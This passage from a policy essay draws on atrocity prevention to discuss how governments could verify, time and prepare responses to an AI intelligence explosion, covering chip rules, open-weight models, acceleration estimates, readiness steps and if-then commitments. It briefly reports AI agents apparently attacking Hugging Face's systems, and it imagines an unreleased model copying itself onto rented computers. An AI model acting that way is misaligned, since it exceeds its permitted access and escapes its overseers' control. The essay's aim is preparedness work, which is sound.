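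### What inspectors would have to check

In the two-country example, an agreement to stop is worth 0 to each side, while a country that secretly continues gets 5 as long as the other keeps its word. Suppose the other country detects the cheating with probability *q* and immediately restarts its own programme, which leaves both at −5. The cheat can then expect

5 × (1 − *q*) − 5 × *q* = 5 − 10*q*.

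This falls below zero once *q* is above one half, so inspectors would have to catch more than half of violations. They would also have to catch them quickly, because a cheat that went undetected for a year might already have most of its gain.

An agreement to limit AI research would be difficult to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but they can't count the ideas and code that make software better. The agreement would probably have to limit something easier to measure, such as the number of chips a company uses for training and experiments. Inspectors would still need to know what the chips were doing, which they can't tell from outside the building.

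Researchers have started to work on this problem. Chan and colleagues cite two reports from 2025, *Verifying international agreements on AI* by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, which proposes six layers of verification, and *Verification for international AI governance* by Harack, Trager and colleagues. Chan and colleagues also ask governments to fund further research and prepare tools in advance, which suggests that it may not yet be possible to verify a pause.

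Secrecy is another obstacle. An inspector who sees enough to rule out cheating may also learn how a company speeds up its research. Anthropic withheld evidence from METR's published review partly because it feared helping competitors, and it would be unlikely to show Chinese inspectors more. Inspectors from a neutral country might be more acceptable, but both sides would have to trust them to keep secrets.

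Restrictions on chip exports don't depend on such trust, because one country can impose them without the other's consent. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips and servers. These rules resemble sanctions against perpetrators of atrocities, except that the country imposing them is doing the same research itself. If they worked perfectly, they would produce the result in the example where A continues and B stops, with A getting 5 and B getting −10. China would have good reason to see this as an attempt to win the race rather than to make it safer, and two of its ministries have objected.

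### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models also complicate restraint by one country, because their developers publish the trained parameters so that others can download and run them. Epoch AI's *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (2026), which Chan and colleagues cite, puts these models four months behind the frontier.

Suppose every frontier company were in one country and its government stopped them all. If developers elsewhere continued at their present speed, open-weight models would match the stopped companies' models after about four months and then surpass them. The pause would delay worldwide progress by about four months, however long it lasted. The delay would be shorter if a foreign company had a closed model better than the open-weight ones.

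The delay could also be longer. Such comparisons depend on models that outsiders can test, while frontier developers use newer ones internally for months. Developers who are behind can learn from the leaders' published work and products, so they might slow down if the leaders stopped.

An automated research workforce takes more than a copy of a good model. Running the equivalent of millions of researchers requires data centres so large that a small group can't afford them, and a government can find them. Open-weight models therefore weaken a country's restraint less when the fear is an intelligence explosion than when it is a terrorist who needs help making a virus.

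The gap might not stay at four months during an acceleration. Chan and colleagues calculate that if the returns to research effort stayed at their estimated levels and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. At that pace, a leading company would make as much progress in four months as it would in 40 months at today's pace. Followers that had not automated their own research would fall far behind.

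Chan and colleagues point out that the same spread of technology that undermines one country's pause also helps prevent one country or company from dominating the rest. A government that restricted open-weight models to make its pause more effective would give up some of that protection.

### What outsiders can still do

Peacekeeping is the tool of atrocity prevention that applies least well to AI. Outsiders can put pressure on a weak state because it needs aid, trade or protection. Conflict warning systems typically concentrate on about 40 fragile and conflict-affected states, according to Monnier and colleagues, who think this is too narrow even for conflict. The danger from AI comes mainly from two of the most powerful countries, and no coalition will send troops into either to stop a training run. A rival might attack a data centre, but it would be acting to protect itself and could start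 a war.

A few smaller countries have some leverage. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, and a single Dutch company makes the machines that print the finest circuits on them. But both earn a great deal from the AI boom, and Taiwan depends on American protection, so neither is likely to cut off supplies because of a forecast. Smaller countries could more plausibly host negotiations or supply inspectors.

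Regional organisations have been important in atrocity prevention, particularly in Africa, where they pioneered continent-wide warning systems. A country's neighbours have reason to care about a war there because refugees and fighters cross the border. AI acceleration has no comparable group of neighbours. The European Union can regulate companies that want to sell to Europeans, but that gives it less influence over a system that an American company uses only for its own research.

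Monnier and colleagues blame weak responses to the African systems and others like them partly on unclear triggers. They recommend clear thresholds for action and procedures that agencies agree on, which warning systems for AI could still adopt. The American and Chinese governments announced their incident channel without publishing thresholds or procedures.

Local knowledge carries over better to AI if "local" means close to the research. Monnier and colleagues want prevention to move from a "Superman" approach, in which powerful outsiders fly in to negotiate, to a "sprinkler system" of local groups that can act on trouble themselves. With AI, the local groups are engineers, data centre operators and the companies that rogue agents break into. Hugging Face, for example, disclosed the attack on its systems four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible.

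Local early warning works best when the people who notice a problem can also respond to it. Members of a peace committee can talk to the families on both sides of a feud, but an engineer who sees AI research speeding up usually can't slow it down. Data centre operators might be able to, and Chan and colleagues suggest that governments work with them and the AI companies on ways to pause particular research workloads. A government could set this up at home without waiting for a treaty. If it later reached an agreement with a rival, inspectors could check the arrangements already in place.

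## Less time to respond, and what can be prepared

A government that is able to pause research workloads still has to do it in time. For AI and atrocities alike, a warning is useful only if

lead time > time to recognise the danger + time to decide + time to act.

Better forecasting can lengthen the lead time, the period in which prevention still works. Preparation shortens the time needed to respond, even if forecasts never improve.

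In 1973, Israel got an accurate warning too late for its defence plans, which counted on about 48 hours' notice to call up the reserves. The warning that finally convinced its leaders came roughly ten hours before Egypt and Syria attacked. Regan Copple's *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* uses this war and Pearl Harbor to argue that planners shouldn't count on an unambiguous warning. Officials who wait for certainty lose time they could have used to prepare.

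### A fast genocide with a long warning period

The genocide in Rwanda lasted about a hundred days, but the danger had been growing for much longer:

- **1992:** reports of death lists are already circulating.
- **January 1994:** an informant warns UN peacekeepers of a militia's plans.
- **21 February 1994:** gunmen murder Félicien Gatabazi, a government minister and opposition leader.
- **6 April 1994:** attackers shoot down the president's plane, and the mass killing begins within hours.
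- **21 April 1994:** the UN Security Council cuts the peacekeeping force to about 270.
- **17 May 1994:** the Council reverses itself and authorises 5,500 troops.

By 25 July, when the killing was largely over, only about 550 of those troops were in Rwanda, according to the UN's 1999 inquiry. The UN had taken 16 weeks from the start of the killing to decide on a larger force and deploy a tenth of it. Gatabazi's murder came six weeks before the killing began, and the informant's warning came 12 weeks before. Of the three signs, only the 1992 reports came more than 16 weeks before the killing.

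But those reports may not have been usable warnings. Meyer and colleagues found that the early evidence about Rwanda was more ambiguous than later writers claimed. If an official in 1992 could not reasonably have inferred from a death list that genocide was likely, the real lead time was closer to 12 weeks.

Governments could act much faster when they had a plan and wanted to use it. French troops landed in Kigali on 9 April, three days after the killing began, and Belgian and Italian troops followed. They came to evacuate foreigners, which governments routinely plan for, and soon left. Protecting Rwandans would have been harder and taken longer, but that too would have started sooner if somebody had planned it.

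### A timetable for acceleration

How much time an intelligence explosion would leave depends largely on the returns to research effort, *r*. In the simplest model, software improvements drive the research that produces the next ones, and doubling the research workforce doubles the rate of new improvements. Each doubling of software quality then takes

2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the last. If *r* is 1.5, that is 2^(−1/3), or about 0.79. Adding up ten such doublings, each 79% as long as the one before, gives about 4.4 times the length of the first. By then progress is ten times as fast as at the start.

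Converting this into months requires the length of the first doubling. Chan and colleagues use 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements take to double training efficiency. The table applies that figure to *r* = 1.5 and to the lowest and highest of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates.

| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Doublings until progress is ten times as fast | Time needed |
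|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 89% | 20 | 37 months |
| 1.5 | 79% | 10 | 20 months |
| 1.9 | 72% | 7 | 14 months |

In the supplement to their paper, Chan and colleagues estimate that about 17 months after full automation, companies would need only about five weeks to make as much progress as they now make in a year. For their *r* of 1.39, the simple formula gives 23 months. The difference comes from λ, which measures how strongly progress responds to more labour. The simple formula sets λ at 1, while Chan and colleagues use 1.40, which means that doubling the workforce makes the rate of new improvements 2.6 times as high. Estimates that use the same *r* can therefore differ by half a year on how long governments would have to respond.

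These calculations start at full automation and assume that progress is then at its present pace. If partial automation had already doubled the pace by that point, the first doubling would take 2.25 months and all the times in the table would halve.

An acceleration like this is hard to notice at first. With *r* at 1.5, the second doubling takes about four weeks less than the first, a difference that one early or late training run could hide. The pace doubles in 11 months and reaches tenfold less than nine months later. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) extends Chan and colleagues' model to study how early an observer could tell acceleration from steady exponential growth. The original model can't be used to answer this because it has no randomness.

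Suppose prevention stops working once progress is ten times as fast, though nobody knows the real threshold. An official who waits until the pace has doubled would then have less than nine months left. A review like METR's at Anthropic, which took eleven weeks, would leave about six months to decide and act, and the size of the speed-up might still be uncertain afterwards, as it was after METR's.

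### How long laws take

Recent AI laws mostly took longer than that.

| | Introduced | Signed or adopted | Takes effect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 12 months |
| New York RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | 22 months |
| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk systems | April 2021 | June 2024 | from December 2027 | 80 months |

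The 12-month figure for California leaves out an earlier bill, which legislators spent most of 2024 on and the governor vetoed. Counting from that bill, the state needed almost two years. The European date is later than the one in the original act because the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems, some of them to August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026).

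These laws mostly require companies to assess risks, report incidents and publish what they are doing. None of them sets a limit on the pace of research, which would be harder to agree on. A government that started writing a law on automated research after the pace had doubled would probably finish after the explosion. Governments can move faster without legislation. The White House accord came 11 weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems, but nobody can enforce the accord.

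In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse explain why faster technology doesn't bring faster decisions. People still need time to think and talk, and institutions have fixed schedules. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the US Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the trial results. One possible reason is that the agency has to announce such meetings at least 15 days in advance.

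They also imagine the Cuban missile crisis happening ten times as fast, which would have compressed it into 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, thought that if his side had had to decide within 24 hours, the course it took would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks."

AI could shorten some of this work. An official could use it to analyse a company's reports overnight or draft a regulation in an afternoon. This is why Chan and colleagues want governments to find safe ways to use AI in policymaking. But AI wouldn't shorten a legally required notice period. Officials would also be relying on AI systems for advice about whether AI systems were getting out of control.

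### Bottlenecks and earlier singularities

All these timetables make the strong assumption that nothing else slows the research down. In 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a curve of the same general kind to two thousand years of world population, and it reached infinity on 13 November 2026. The population growth rate peaked in the 1960s and has since fallen by more than half. The curve fitted the past well, but it didn't include the factors that would lead people to have fewer children.

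In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord describes how a lower limit on generation time, the time between one round of improvement and the next, could stop AI research from speeding up in the same way. With such a limit, growth could level off long before the simple model breaks down.

For example, large training runs can take three months. If each doubling of software quality required a new run of that length, the first two doublings at *r* = 1.5 would take 4.5 and 3.6 months as before, but every later one would take three. Ten doublings would take 32 months instead of 20, and progress would never exceed 1.5 times its starting speed, which would hardly count as an explosion.

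The limit is less strict than this example suggests. A single run might more than double the quality of the software, and developers can keep improving a model after its initial training. Ord wants researchers to measure and track generation times carefully. He also cautions that if an AI measure grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, it is accelerating, but that doesn't show it is heading for a singularity.

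Computing power for experiments could be a tighter limit. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu's main model suggests that researchers' labour can largely replace chips, but a second model, in which experiments grow along with the largest training runs, suggests that labour can hardly replace them at all.

Bottlenecks would give governments more time, but governments would still have reason to prepare. If the acceleration took five years instead of 20 months, they might be able to pass a new law in time, but officials couldn't know at the start how long the acceleration would take.

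Governments also have the period before full automation, when companies hand over more and more of their research to AI. In this respect the danger may resemble Rwanda, where the crisis moved fast after years of warning. By Anthropic's own index, AI led about a quarter of the company's research in August 2026. If officials treat that as a usable warning, they have the months or years until full automation in addition to the time in the table, but if they wait for proof that the loop sustains itself, they have only the time left by then.

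### Readiness in steps

Preparing the response before the danger is certain is the lesson from atrocity prevention that people most often expect to apply to AI. Monnier and colleagues find that conflict early warning systems are seldom connected to a set of actions designed for prevention, so when a warning comes, officials have to work out a response as well as decide whether to respond.

George and Holl argue that leaders who receive an ambiguous warning have more choices than acting fully or waiting. They can look for better information. They can raise their readiness by degrees, taking easy, reversible steps first and more demanding ones as the evidence gets stronger. They can also rehearse the decision by working out what they would do if the warning proved right.

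Graduated readiness suits a danger whose probability experts can't agree on, because an official can support the first step while doubting that the last will ever be necessary. For AI acceleration, a government might adopt steps such as these (the thresholds are only examples):

1. **Now:** choose the agency that would lead a response, and have companies report how fast their research is moving.
2. **When AI leads half of a company's research:** station evaluators there, and test with a data centre operator whether it can pause one research workload without cutting off other customers.
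3. **When progress is twice as fast as it used to be:** require the company to get approval before it enlarges its automated workforce.
4. **When evaluators find that the loop sustains itself:** limit how much capabilities may increase within a given period.

These steps assume that the signs appear in order. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had already reached twice its earlier pace in October 2026, which would trigger the third step, but progress was only about halfway to the second step by the company's own index. A government would have to decide in advance whether any one sign is enough.

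Raising readiness can also alarm rivals. A country that mobilises its army may frighten a neighbour into attacking first, and a country that prepares to control its AI companies may lead a rival to think it expects a breakthrough. Exercises and reporting rules are unlikely to have this effect, but a sudden order to guard data centres might.

### Rehearsing the decision

Rehearsal reduces the time needed to decide, and it can also show that no response exists. Suppose an unreleased model copies itself onto rented computers. Officials who work through this for an afternoon have to say who would notice, which agency would take charge and what law would let it order a cloud company to shut the machines down. If nobody knows, they can work on filling the gap before a real incident.

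The Council on Foreign Relations' *American Crisis Management for a New Era* has a checklist for the first hours and days of a foreign policy crisis, based on interviews with two dozen experienced policy planners. It is deliberately generic so that officials can use it in any such crisis. A checklist isn't enough, though, because officials also have to choose their goals. A pilot whose engine fails can follow a fixed procedure because the only aim is to land safely, but a president who learns that an AI company's research is speeding up has to weigh the danger against medical benefits and a rival's progress. The Council therefore adds playbooks that help officials compare their options in particular situations.

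Chan and colleagues recommend war games that simulate an intelligence explosion, and several organisations already run exercises on related subjects. These would be most useful if they included the people who would have to make the decision, because a deputy who has practised agreeing to a pause can do little if the president has never considered one.

A rehearsal for one scenario can leave a government badly prepared for another. An influenza pandemic was at the top of Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the plans made no allowance for people without symptoms spreading the disease, which happened with COVID-19. A government that rehearsed only for an escaped model might have no idea what to do about a company whose systems obeyed it perfectly and were improving ten times as fast as anyone else's.

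### What a government would have to be able to do

In August 2026, Isaak Mengesha and four colleagues published a pilot of a method meant to avoid this trap. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* starts from what a government must be able to do in many different crises, without trying to say which is likeliest. Defence planners have worked this way for decades. The team proceeded as follows:

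1. They chose four classes of crisis, namely loss of control over AI, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-assisted cyberattacks.
2. For each class, they picked three questions with two possible answers, such as whether somebody intended the harm. Three such questions have eight combinations of answers, and the team looked for a scenario to fit each.
3. They listed 65 government capabilities, each of which pairs an action with a target, such as containing a deployed system.
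4. They asked whether each scenario called for the capability, whether a competent government could improvise it in time and whether anything could replace it. They then scored its effectiveness and its harmful side effects from 1 to 3.
5. They compared the capabilities under different decision rules. One rule favours whatever helps in the most scenarios without serious side effects, and another counts only the worst cases.

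Stating the questions in advance makes the choice of scenarios less arbitrary. When American officials drew up 15 national planning scenarios in the 2000s, 12 concerned terrorism, which skewed the list of capabilities based on them.

The team judged that a government could improvise few of the capabilities it would need. The gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could provide without preparation was 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power. It was smaller for biological attacks (38%) and cyberattacks (36%), where existing institutions could handle part of the response.

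Coordination between institutions and joint action with other countries ranked near the top under almost every decision rule. If that result holds up, governments could start with these two without first agreeing on how likely an intelligence explosion is. The exception was a rule that counted only capabilities able to stop a crisis by themselves. Coordination between institutions met that standard in 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing deployed systems.

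Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 capabilities that the team rated, with no substitute for any of them, so a government could spend heavily on eleven and still fail because the twelfth didn't work. If each of the 12 had a 90% chance of working and the failures were independent, all of them would work only 28% of the time.

These results are weak evidence. The team rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and assigned the scores itself instead of asking a panel of experts. If no government has ever tried something, a score for its effectiveness is an informed guess. The team says it treats the results as tentative and offers them mainly to show how the method works. A full version would need thousands of judgements, and the team suggests that language models could make some of them once someone has checked the models against experts.

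The pilot also covers acceleration in less depth than the crises that might follow from it. Only the loss-of-control scenarios vary by whether AI has improved itself, and none of the questions is about speed. In the scenario "Winning the AGI Race", none of the rated capabilities was indispensable. The team suggests that its list may have a gap, or that an emergency response may not be able to solve the problem of such a race. If it can't, governments would have to rely on rules already in force before the race begins.

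### Promises made in advance

The method deliberately does not specify when a government should act. If-then commitments are meant to settle that by tying a measure to a threshold, so nobody has to predict when a system will cross it or start debating the measure during a crisis. This should reduce the decision time in the lead-time condition almost to zero.

In practice, people often reopen the decision. President Obama said in August 2012 that the use of chemical weapons in Syria would cross a "red line". A year later, a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. Obama asked Congress to authorise a military strike, then accepted a Russian proposal under which Syria would give up its chemical weapons. Supporters of that deal point to the large stockpile it removed. But when Obama drew the line, he left open how he would respond if it was crossed, so his government had to work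 that out after the attack. The line also covered only chemical weapons, and the killing of civilians by other means continued.

Frontier developers have voluntarily made commitments of this kind. In 2023, Anthropic promised not to train more capable models unless it had adequate safeguards, but it dropped the pledge in February 2026. Under version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it would no longer pause for lack of safeguards if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Mengesha and colleagues write that any slowdown now depends on rivals taking measures that Anthropic can verify. The new policy relies more on published safety plans and risk reports.

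Anthropic's reason for the change was that pausing alone, while less careful companies carried on, might not make the world safer. However, the old promise was useful because it applied even when keeping it was difficult, and a company is most likely to be in a close race when pausing would set it back the most. AI companies did pause some work later in 2026, but they did so after security incidents, not because a model had crossed a threshold for the speed of research.

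Two companies can also get stuck when each has promised to slow down if the other does. They keep their promises if they slow down together, but also if neither ever slows down. Somebody has to get them to slow down at the same time and check that they have. A government can do this for the companies in its own country by setting one rule for all of them. The rule would not cover companies abroad, so it might need a clause that suspends it if they pulled ahead.

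Such a clause would weaken the rule, though less than letting each company judge whether its lead is large enough. The government could specify what evidence counts, and a company under pressure from its investors would not make the decision.

### When nobody agrees on the threshold

The usefulness of an if-then commitment depends on its threshold. Mengesha and colleagues note that companies' published thresholds differ considerably and that outsiders have no reliable way to confirm whether a system has crossed one. This leads to disputes. Ajeya Cotra, for example, thinks Anthropic has already passed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

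For automated research, there isn't even an agreed measure on which to set a threshold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from how much research it produces with a given amount of computing power. A system might be able to do 95% of the tasks but cost so much to run that its company could afford the equivalent of only a hundred researchers. It would pass a capability threshold without speeding up the company's research much. If the cost then fell by 99%, the same chips would support the equivalent of ten thousand researchers, with the share of tasks still at 95%.

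Uncertainty about a threshold can also stop people from cooperating. In *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) had people play a game in which they could jointly pay to avoid a catastrophe. Players often avoided the catastrophe when they knew fairly precisely how much they had to contribute. When they were very uncertain about the amount, they tended to leave others to pay, and the catastrophe became almost inevitable. A vague threshold for AI might similarly give every company a reason to wait for the others to act.

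A government can reduce this problem without a perfect metric. It can attach minor responses to low thresholds, so that a mistake does little harm, and ask for several kinds of evidence before it takes a disruptive step. It can also let an independent body decide whether a company has crossed a threshold. People would still argue about where to set the thresholds, but they would do so years before anyone's research depended on the answer.

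Acting too early and acting too late also do unequal harm. A needless three-month pause at today's pace delays three months of progress, but if research is running ten times as fast, a pause that comes three months late allows what would now be two and a half years of progress. This favours setting thresholds early if an explosion is reasonably likely. If it is very unlikely, needless pauses will do more harm than they prevent, and a government that keeps ordering them will lose the credibility it needs for a real emergency.

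### Powers that outlast the emergency

A government could misuse the power to stop research quickly. It could spare a favoured company from a pause, use the pause to punish another company for its politics, or take over the paused systems itself. Concentration of power is one of the feared dangers of an intelligence explosion, and a badly designed defence could also cause it.

Emergency powers tend to last. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, and presidents have renewed it every year since. Mengesha and colleagues allow for this by scoring harmful side effects separately from effectiveness. They reserve the worst score for harm that continues for years after a measure ends or that falls on people who faced little of the risk. A measure can therefore be among the most effective and the most damaging, which a single combined score would hide.

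A frightened government will improvise, so leaving the law as it is would not protect anyone against misuse. Congress passed the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded the government's surveillance powers, within 45 days of the September 11, 2001 attacks. Legislators who write an emergency law for AI before a crisis have time to define what it covers. They can apply it equally to every company above a certain size and have it expire unless the legislature renews it.

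Even a carefully written power makes it quicker to act for bad reasons as well as good ones. This is a reason to prepare more fully the measures that are easy to reverse and hard to turn into control of an industry. An order that pauses one research workload for two weeks meets both conditions, while an order that transfers a company's most capable model to the government meets neither.

Court review need not take much time. A pause could take effect at once and lapse after three days unless a judge confirmed it. If the judge refused, even a company doing research ten times as fast as today would have lost only a month's progress at today's pace.
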